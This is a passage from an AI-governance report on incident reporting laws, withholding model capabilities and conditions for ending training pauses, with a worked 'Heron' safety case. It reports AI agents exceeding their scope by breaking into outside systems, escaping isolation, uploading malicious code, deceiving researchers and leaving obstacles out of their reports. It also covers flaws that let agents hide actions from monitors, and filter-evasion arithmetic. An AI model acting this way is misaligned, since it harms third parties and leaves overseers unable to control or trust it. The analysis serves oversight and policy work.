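It is uncertain whether SB 53 required a report. The attack did not cause a billion dollars of damage, and there is no sign that it injured anyone, so the only plausible category is deception. The agents got around their isolation, but OpenAI could argue that a hidden message board was not a deceptive technique aimed at the developer, or that the evaluation was designed to bring out hacking. A critic could answer that it was designed to bring out hacking of the assigned targets, which did not include Hugging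 Face. If the duty applied, the report was due by 4 August. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in early September.

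These breaches fit SB 53's reporting criteria even less well. Malicious code ran on strangers' computers, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The models also had little need to deceive Anthropic, because a faulty configuration had left the connection open. An AI model can therefore break into several organisations without clearly triggering a duty to report under California law. The EU code might well have required a report of the same breaches within five days.

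In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached government websites in the United States. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), citing Euronews, says agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked government sites in the United States and Australia. The Associated Press says OpenAI's agents "probed" the American sites, which could mean they looked for a weakness without getting in.

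### The Medicare portal and the legal clocks

The Australian case is the best test of the deadlines. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

OpenAI may have found out on any day from 1 to 31 August, so it took between 10 and 40 days to give notice. The next table shows whether a report made to each authority on 10 September would have been on time, assuming OpenAI found out on 31 August, the date most favourable to it.

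| Rule | Due date if OpenAI learned on 31 August | A report on 10 September | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | 15 September | On time only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 3 September | At least a week late | No; not yet in force, and it has the same narrow definition |
| EU code, 5 days | 5 September | At least five days late | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
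| EU code, 15 days | 15 September | On time only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August | Only if it caused one of the other listed harms |

These answers assume that nobody was hurt and that Medicare kept running. If the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the portal, the EU's two-day limit would have required a report by 2 September. The earlier version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the event too, since no user had asked the agent to enter the portal. However, OpenAI could have disputed whether the event showed an increased risk of critical harm.

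The answers for the EU code are the least certain, and nobody can tell from the published deadlines whether an attack on Australia counts. The definition that DLA Piper quotes does not restrict harm to Europe, so the AI Office could argue that such an attack counts. OpenAI could reply that European law protects Europeans, or that the model involved was not on the EU market.

All of these reports would have gone to California, New York or Brussels. None of the three laws generally requires the developer to tell the victim, who has the most urgent use for the information. If OpenAI had told Australian officials as soon as it knew, they could have changed passwords and searched their records in August. A pause rule, or any of these laws, could fix this with little extra effort by requiring developers to notify the owner of an affected system within a day or two.

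OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first 44 to 74 of the 84 days, so even immediate notice would have come more than six weeks after the event. New York's rule would not have required earlier notice, even if it had been in force and had clearly covered the event, because no reporting deadline applies to an incident that the developer has not noticed.

Better detection would have saved more time than a shorter deadline. The law could require developers to search the logs of every agent with network access at least weekly, and auditors could plant a fake intrusion to check that someone notices. Letting victims start the reporting process also helps. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU code asks signatories to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. California and New York must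 accept reports from the public. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because the company disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it.

### Blame and candour

People report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm doubts whether this will hold in practice, but compares it to EU data-protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions.

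Aviation has gone furthest with this idea. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes their names and circulates the lessons. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no fine or suspension. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must immediately notify a separate investigator of any accident, and that investigator publishes its findings.

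AI developers could likewise report near misses confidentially and have a strict duty to report serious incidents. But removing names works much less well for AI companies than for pilots. Thousands of pilots could have landed on the wrong runway, but a report that a developer's agents attacked a model-hosting site would identify the company. Pilots also have a stronger reason to report hazards because they are on board when something goes wrong, whereas an AI company may gain a good deal from continuing to run an unsafe agent that harms strangers.

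The EU's maximum fines for failing to report are much larger than American ones. Suppose Heron's developer expects that reporting an incident would lead to $20 million in legal costs, and it sees a one-in-four chance that California would discover its silence. The expected penalty for staying silent is at most $250,000, so the fine alone gives it little reason to report. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the expected penalty at the same one-in-four chance would be up to $150 million. American fines are small enough that reporting depends mostly on the company's good faith and its fear of exposure. In California and New York, the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

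Employees can make it riskier for a developer to conceal an incident by reporting it themselves. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to their concerns. These protections don't cover an engineer in another department who sees a suspicious log, but California's general whistleblower law does if she reports a violation.

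Conditional pauses further discourage candour. If every reported escape stops training for a month, the company has a strong reason to call the next one a configuration error. A regulator could counter this by making the pause longer when a company conceals an escape than when it reports one. A company that reported an escape promptly would have to fix the cause and pass its exit test before resuming training. If an outsider found the escape first, the company would also have to show why its monitoring had missed it, or why managers had kept quiet. Prompt reporting would also protect the company from fines, but not from the pause itself, because reports that never led to a pause would be useless as triggers.

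### Too many reports

A definition based on failed controls would produce many more reports than SB 53 does, and a small agency could easily miss the important ones. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, the monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's results. At that rate, a company running 10 million such tasks a day would flag about 6,300 a day. Nobody could read that many reports, and most would concern actions that stayed on the user's machine.

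Companies' reporting deadlines could depend on how far an action got. If Heron reached someone else's system or got around a control meant to contain it, the developer would send an individual report within 72 hours. For less serious failures, it would send monthly totals by type and a few full examples chosen at random. A sudden rise in the totals could lead to an investigation before anyone was harmed. The agency would still receive some false alarms, but it could remove them from the count once the company had explained them.

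Early reports are often wrong because the company has barely begun to investigate. The EU code therefore asks for an initial report followed by regular updates. California and New York allow amended reports but don't require them, so their regulators might never learn the cause. A long investigation also risks losing evidence. As act legal explains, the Commission thinks relevant information can easily be lost or overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident, and expects developers to keep records before anything happens. For AI agents, this means storing logs for at least as long as an incident might go unnoticed. If OpenAI had deleted logs after 30 days, it would have lost the original record of the Medicare incident before learning of it.

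### Who gets to read the reports

There is good reason to keep part of an incident report secret, because it may describe an unrepaired flaw that attackers could exploit. But California and New York exempt whole reports from public records requests and publish only anonymised annual summaries, which leave out trade secrets and anything that could threaten security. An incident that California reviewed in February 2027 would normally appear in the January 2028 summary. Developers might have replaced the model, the sandbox and the monitor several times by then. Officials in both states may share reports with other government bodies sooner, but the laws provide no way to warn other developers.

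According to UA.News, Amodei wants companies to report serious incidents publicly, as part of the risk-assessment duties he would put into federal law. Anthropic had already made its own breaches public, so he was asking competitors to accept a burden his company had already taken on, though Anthropic would also benefit from learning about their failures. Public reporting would let outsiders check whether companies had kept a promise to pause after an incident, which confidential reporting would not allow.

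A developer could publish the details of an incident in stages. Within a few days, it could announce that an agent had entered an outside system, which model was involved and what work had stopped. It could send the technical cause privately to other developers using the same software, and publish it once they had repaired the flaw. Security researchers already handle ordinary software bugs in much the same way. The affected organisation should have some say over whether the announcement names it, since naming a hospital, for example, might attract further attacks.

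Countries also need to warn each other about incidents. On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel that it and China can use to tell each other about AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay, calling it a hotline. Its clearest use would be to prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's network without being told to, Chinese officials might reasonably assume that an American agency had sent it. A quick message explaining what the agent was and how to stop it could prevent retaliation.

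The federal government can send that message only if it knows about the incident. Under SB 53, an American developer would report a qualifying incident to California within 15 days, and state officials could then decide whether to tell the federal government. If the agent had caused no injury and deceived nobody, the developer might not have to report it. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to tell the federal government within hours when one of their agents enters a foreign system. Even this rule would not have helped in a case like Medicare, where the company didn't know for at least six weeks.

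## Withholding capabilities when safeguards fall short

If a test shows that Heron's misuse filter is weak, or an incident report shows that Heron has attacked a supplier, its developer has to decide who may keep using it and for what. Withholding means keeping a model, or one of its abilities, from some or all users because safeguards are not good enough. The model stays as capable as before, and the developer can keep training its successor.

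### From one blocked ability to no use at all

The table lists the forms of withholding from the mildest to the most severe.

| Form | Heron's case | Risks it lowers | Risks it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one ability | Heron refuses to write attack code for anyone | Misuse by ordinary customers | People who get round the refusal; theft of the weights |
| Limiting it to vetted users | Only approved security teams get attack code | Misuse by strangers | A dishonest employee or stolen password at an approved team |
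| Delaying release | Only the company's staff use Heron | Misuse by customers, for now | Misbehaviour during internal use; theft |
| Withdrawing a released model | The company switches Heron off for customers | Further misuse and accidents outside | Whatever people have already learned or copied; internal use |
| Stopping internal use | Only safety testers run Heron, in isolation | Most misbehaviour inside the company | Theft; accidents during testing |

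Blocking, vetting, delay and withdrawal mostly protect against people who would misuse Heron. They protect much less against a model that goes beyond its instructions, because that can happen during internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so no limit on release could have stopped them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI's customers had a better-protected system than its researchers did.

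OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, assigns different safeguards to each stage: sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment for release to customers. A company can also decide stage by stage whether to withhold a model. Keeping Heron from customers may be enough if its misuse filter fails, but the engineers should lose access too if Heron disobeys its instructions.

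A blocked ability can also be copied through the parts of a model that remain on sale. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a second model trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills useful for attacks without the original's refusals. Withdrawing Heron later would not remove those skills from the second model.

### Testing whether safeguards are good enough

"Safeguards fall short" is too vague to trigger anything. A developer can make it measurable in four steps:

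1. Name the harm, such as a cyberattack that causes at least $1 billion of damage.
2. Estimate how much the model adds to an attacker's chance of success, compared with the tools already available.
3. Measure how often the safeguards fail when skilled testers attack them.
4. Combine these figures and compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.

Failure rates are easy to misread. Suppose Heron's filter stops 99% of attempts to get attack code, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. About ten will succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

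1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The filter alone barely hinders a patient attacker. If the company bans any account after five blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has a 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% chance of getting an answer before the ban. With 20 accounts and 100 attempts, the chance is 63%.

Finally, the company adds a monitor that reviews whatever got past the filter and catches 80% of the leaks in time for the company to stop the attack. One attempt in 500 now produces a usable answer, and the attacker with 20 accounts has an 18% chance of getting one.

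To turn this into a risk, suppose that 50 groups a year seriously try to cause a billion-dollar attack, and that Heron's help raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The number of extra attacks per year is

50 × (chance that a group gets the help) × 0.009

| Safeguards | Chance that a group gets the help | Extra attacks per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.45 | 2 years |
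| Filter; 1,000 attempts | 99.996% | 0.45 | 2 years |
| Filter and bans; 20 accounts | 63% | 0.29 | 3.5 years |
| Filter, bans and monitoring; 20 accounts | 18% | 0.08 | 12 years |
| Filter, bans and monitoring; one account | 1% | 0.0045 | 220 years |

If the company had set a limit of one extra attack per century, only the last row would pass. It passes because an identity check stops people from opening 20 accounts, so the company might gain more from working on that check than from improving the filter. Vetting could also keep the risk under the limit. If it cut the number of hostile groups with access from 50 to two, they would cause only one extra attack in about 300 years, even with 20 accounts each. The company can therefore use the test to choose the mildest form of withholding that keeps the risk under the limit, and to announce what would lift the restriction.

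These numbers are invented, and the second step would be the least reliable in practice. Testers can estimate Heron's contribution by giving one group of volunteers the unfiltered model and another only ordinary tools, then setting both groups a harmless task of similar difficulty. But if the contribution were ten times larger than they estimated, the last row would become one attack in about 22 years and fail. A cautious company would therefore use the top of the plausible range. Attempts are also rarely independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse and share it.

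How low a safeguard's failure rate must be depends on the harm. OpenAI used automated attackers to try to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training a copy. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the updated ones on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The second rate, one in 500, is the same as in Heron's case. It is probably low enough here, since training a model takes many samples, but it would be much too high if a single answer could cause the harm.

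OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) roughly follows the order of the four steps, from capabilities to threats to safeguards. The final comparison is less exact because OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

The test also works for a model that misbehaves without an attacker, although account bans are then irrelevant. If Heron does a million tasks a month and seriously misbehaves in one of every 100,000 tasks, and the monitor misses a fifth of those cases, the company should expect two undetected cases a month.

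### Release decisions since GPT-2

| Model | What the company withheld, and from whom | Reason | What would lift the limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full model, from the public | Fake news and spam | More evidence about misuse | Full release in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Whole model, from all but selected partners | Skill at finding security flaws | Better safeguards; no figure | Newer Mythos and Fable models followed |
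| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Strongest cyber abilities, from all but trusted testers | Critical cyber level | Approval of the individual user | Stricter limits in GPT-6.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Whole model, from all customers | Acted beyond its instructions | No stated test | Scrapped; GPT-6.2 Astra took its place |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Whole model, from all but vetted partners | Further testing | No stated test or date | Open to paying users two weeks later |
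| New Claude models, November 2026 | General release | Weak misuse classifiers | Better classifiers; no figure | Still paused on 30 November |

OpenAI first published a small version of GPT-2, an early text generator. It published larger versions over the next nine months, then released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had trained and published a model of the same size. The delay probably prevented little harm, but it established the practice of releasing a model in stages while watching how people use it.

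The restriction on Mythos Preview has mattered less as Anthropic has released other models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company kept updating its Mythos and Fable lines in the months before the November pause.

Google lifted its limit on Argon fastest. It first offered the model through its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google continued testing in the meantime and opened the model to paying users after two weeks. Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described it as available for everyone, but users of the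 free service still had to wait. The cheaper of the two qualifying plans costs $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. That price would hardly deter an attacker, so the remaining limit looks commercial.

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers and sold access to the rest. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days.

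OpenAI tightened that limit when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also easier to jailbreak in early tests. OpenAI responded by making it refuse more high-risk requests, which left it less useful than the old model even for permitted security work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer reduced refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. OpenAI withheld more when the model's ability grew and a safeguard weakened, as a conditional rule ought to require, but OpenAI alone judged how much more was enough.

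*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work.

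GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in place of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, has a similar weakness. OpenAI found that it leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI never published a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

Anthropic said on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had no announced end date, and existing Claude models stayed on sale. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation but confuses the release pause with the six-week delay to pretraining.

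Anthropic's exit condition names the safeguard that has to improve, but it would be far more useful if it included a maximum failure rate. Without one, the company can declare the classifiers good enough whenever it wants to launch.

### Weights that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, ban the people who use them, or repair a filter on their copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects evidence on how easily people can remove the built-in safeguards. One team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing, and another did something similar with about 100 training examples. People can also attack a hosted model this way if the company lets customers fine-tune it, but the company can then notice and revoke their access.

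In the worked example, publishing Heron's weights would remove the bans and the monitoring, and attackers could strip out the filter. The risk would then match the table's first row, at about one extra attack every two years. A developer that wants to publish should therefore first train away the model's refusals and run the safeguard test on the result. If that version exceeds the limit, the developer should not publish the weights, because it could not restrict the model afterwards.

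Open weights also bring benefits that hosted models can't fully match. People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and study them without asking permission. Toh and Jain acknowledge these benefits and would restrict only the most capable models.

### A proposal for three tiers

Toh and Jain would sort AI systems into tiers according to how much access the public should have:

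- **Learning.** Deliberately limited models for education, with open weights and anonymous use.
- **Exploration.** More capable models for research and business, with identity checks and usage records that become stricter as capability rises.
- **Frontier.** The most capable models, available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. The weights stay private and the provider logs all use.

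A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the highest one applies. For example, Heron would belong in the frontier tier if it could work for long periods with authority over outside systems, even if its developer offered it to schools. When testers show that they can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence.

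The main drawback of Toh and Jain's scheme is its breadth, since the frontier tier would exclude most people who now pay for the leading models, including every individual ChatGPT subscriber who uses Astra. OpenAI's approach lets a student use Astra for chemistry homework but blocks requests for attack code. A regulator could get the same result under Toh and Jain's scheme by treating Heron with its hacking ability and Heron with that ability blocked as separate systems, if the block was hard to remove.

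Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to define the tiers and govern access to them. They think developers who classify their own models lack independent checks, and that laws change too slowly. The United States took a small step towards outside review in June 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for identifying the most capable models. Developers can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before they release it to trusted partners. Thirty days might be enough for officials to run a safeguard test, but the scheme is voluntary, and because the benchmark is secret, outsiders could not check which models should have gone through it.

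### Defenders, favourites and rivals

Withholding capabilities takes tools from defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI concedes that its limits on Astra prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate security work, and these defenders have good reason to want the help. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network for an average of about $168 per attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, with the safeguards off. The simulation was smaller than a real company's network and had no security staff watching it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that many real networks are probably less well protected.

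Vetted users of a model can protect many people who don't have access to it. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a popular mobile operating system that would have let a malicious app read private data. Once the maker fixes such a flaw, every phone owner who installs the update benefits. OpenAI argued in August that capable models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. This argument is strong for widely used software but weaker for a hospital's badly configured network, which no outside team is likely to examine. Vetting programmes should therefore approve security firms that serve small organisations.

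Limited access can also favour large companies and the developer's business partners. A bank in the programme can find its own flaws months before a competitor outside the programme. Developers could reduce this unfairness by publishing their criteria for access, answering applications within a fixed time and letting rejected applicants appeal to an outside body. Limiting access for a short time does less damage, and two weeks of exclusive access to Argon probably gave nobody a lasting advantage.

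A more damaging objection is that rivals will soon offer whatever one company withholds. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it dropped an earlier promise to stop training dangerous models, saying that a lone developer's pause "could result in a world that is less safe" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic has since paused releases on its own, however. Amodei calls such delays costly, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after his announcement. One morning's trading is thin evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a company for delaying a release.

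PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* was only half right when it claimed in November that GPT-6.2 had made publicly available the cyber abilities that OpenAI had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier. The model has the abilities, but the public version refuses much of the work, and OpenAI says access to its cybersecurity functions requires separate vetting. An attacker would have to defeat the safeguards first, which is a realistic worry given the early weakness against jailbreaks.

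Open models are a harder problem because people can misuse them without a jailbreak. By the estimates given earlier, American companies are four to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, several of which publish the weights of their best models. If open models trail by about as much, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August 2026 and April 2027. Those estimates are for general capability, and hacking skill could spread faster or more slowly. On these figures, withholding the model does little more than give defenders some months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

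Once an equally capable open model exists, Heron adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. The risk calculated in the safeguard test then falls below the limit even if the filter has not improved, and the developer can lift the restriction. But each company may use another's release to justify its own. A regulator could prevent some of this by counting only the abilities attackers can already obtain, not those a competitor plans to launch. A competitor's product does not justify releasing something like GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions causes new accidents however many similar models are already in use.

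## Deciding when a pause may end

The exit condition is the hardest part of a conditional pause to write. A trigger usually refers to a past event, such as an escape, so people can check whether it happened. An exit condition relies on a prediction about how a model will behave once work restarts, and further training may change the model.

A useful condition for ending a pause sets a level of risk that the developer could plausibly get down to with a few weeks or months of work. Suppose Heron's developer has stopped training after an escape. Requiring only "a thorough security review" before it resumes would achieve little, because almost any review would qualify. The pause would probably become indefinite if the developer had to wait until nobody could find a flaw in its systems.

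The company should set that level before the pause begins. Once training has stopped, every week costs money and helps competitors, so managers will be tempted to decide that their existing safeguards are good enough. Even a condition written early can contain an exception. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". A competitor's release could therefore give OpenAI a reason to lower its standard during a pause.

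### Repairs, tests and safety cases

| Standard | What Heron's developer must show | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed repairs | It has closed the hole Heron used and fixed every other fault on a list | An auditor can check each item | The list may omit the next hole |
| Passed tests | Heron has completed 3,000 tasks without another escape | Measures how the repaired system performs | Heron may recognise the tests, or change during training |
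| Safety case | A reasoned argument that the restarted run stays below a risk limit | Considers repairs, tests and monitoring together | Relies on judgement, and a persuasive argument can be wrong |

A developer can always finish a list of repairs, but the length of the list is hard to interpret. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Those repairs are useful, but they also show that the systems had many flaws, and we can't tell from the total how many remain.

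The developer can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 40 of them are the same. The second team found two thirds of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about two thirds of all flaws. That implies 75 in total, of which the teams have found 70. If only 10 had been the same, the estimate would be 300, with 200 still to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws first, which makes the estimate too low, but a small overlap is still a clear sign that it is too early to restart.

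Tests show whether the repairs work. In July, OpenAI relied partly on a test that replayed earlier misbehaviour before it gave staff access to its long-running model again. Tests are less suitable for deciding whether to restart a training run, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights, and after three weeks of training Heron will differ from the version that passed.

A safety case can take that change into account. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies write them for decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

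### A safety case for restarting Heron

Suppose Heron escaped through a server that supplied software to its sandbox, and the developer wants to restart reinforcement learning for 30 days. A very short safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** There is less than a 1% chance that Heron will attack an outside system during the 30 days.
- **Argument:** To do so, Heron would have to find a route to the internet, and the monitor would have to miss the escape or catch it too late. Both are unlikely.
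- **Evidence:** Engineers removed the server. Copies of Heron then spent two weeks trying to get out, and from the results the engineers put the chance of another usable route at 10% or less. Staff also simulated 200 escapes, and the monitor caught 190 in time.
- **Rebuttal:** Heron will become better at hacking as it trains.
- **Reply:** Engineers will repeat the escape test every week with the latest saved version, and stop the run if it finds a route.

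The monitor failed in 5% of the simulated escapes, so the estimated risk is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which is below the limit. However, this assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that any route out of the sandbox also lets Heron switch off the monitor. The risk becomes

0.10 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 2.4%

and the developer should not restart.

Such a shared weakness is realistic. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A safety case that relied on this monitoring would have overestimated the protection it provided, however carefully engineers had tested the monitor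 on the actions visible to it.

The case could fail in other ways. The 10% figure is a judgement, and if the true chance were 25%, the risk would exceed 1% even without a shared weakness. The argument also covers only attacks over the internet, although Heron might do harm by hiding a flaw in the company's code. And the people who write the case usually want the run to restart. A good precaution is to give the same evidence to a second team and have it argue that the run is unsafe. If the judge cannot say why the second team is wrong, the pause should continue.

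### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026, during its second training pause of the year. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a passage quoted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express). OpenAI says AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

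The technical part asks developers for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring.

For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, have both people and AI agents review the training tasks, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often the model recognises tests and set thresholds above which development cannot proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people monitoring it could no longer trust that reasoning.

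To test containment, developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack its sandbox, after checking that this is safe. They should also test every service the model could access, including stores of copied web pages. This matters in Heron's case because the sandbox itself might be secure while a server connected to it is not.

The monitoring system should catch nearly all dangerous actions, even if that means some false alarms. Urgent alerts should reach a person on call. Developers should also keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, so that neither an agent nor a careless engineer can erase evidence of an escape.

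IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that several senior managers, including the research leader responsible, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

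Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists further steps, including having staff record dissents before a run that imagine how it might go wrong, and disclosing incidents publicly afterwards. He thinks a company that did all this would be far ahead of current practice, but he would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He worries about any method that relies on listing risks, since a very capable model might do something nobody listed. He doubts that even all these steps together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

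The guidelines work better as a description of good evidence than as a rule for ending a pause. They cover what Heron's developer should test and whom it should ask, but the managers would still need a limit to compare the results with. The three vetoes also offer less protection than they seem to if all three managers read the same report and work for the same chief executive. Still, a company that had to write such a case would find it harder to restart on a general feeling that things had improved.

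### The training pauses of 2026

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Announced exit condition | Judge | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face incident; signs that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring; no pass mark | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August, largest run | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller trials and more evidence of alignment; no pass mark | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
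| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | None reported | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | General concern about security and misuse | Pretraining of its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

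None of these pauses had a published test that an outsider could have applied. OpenAI came closest in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new requirements for isolating untrusted code and cutting research systems off from the internet. Many Astra workloads would stay paused until engineers had moved them to environments that met those requirements. An auditor could have checked whether this condition was met, because it was a list of repairs to complete.

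Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller-scale training, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. On 20 August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the halt as indefinite and quoted OpenAI's Mia Glaese as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted the run eight days later. "Indefinite" turned out to be wrong, but it was fair at the time because nobody outside the company could have known what would end the halt.

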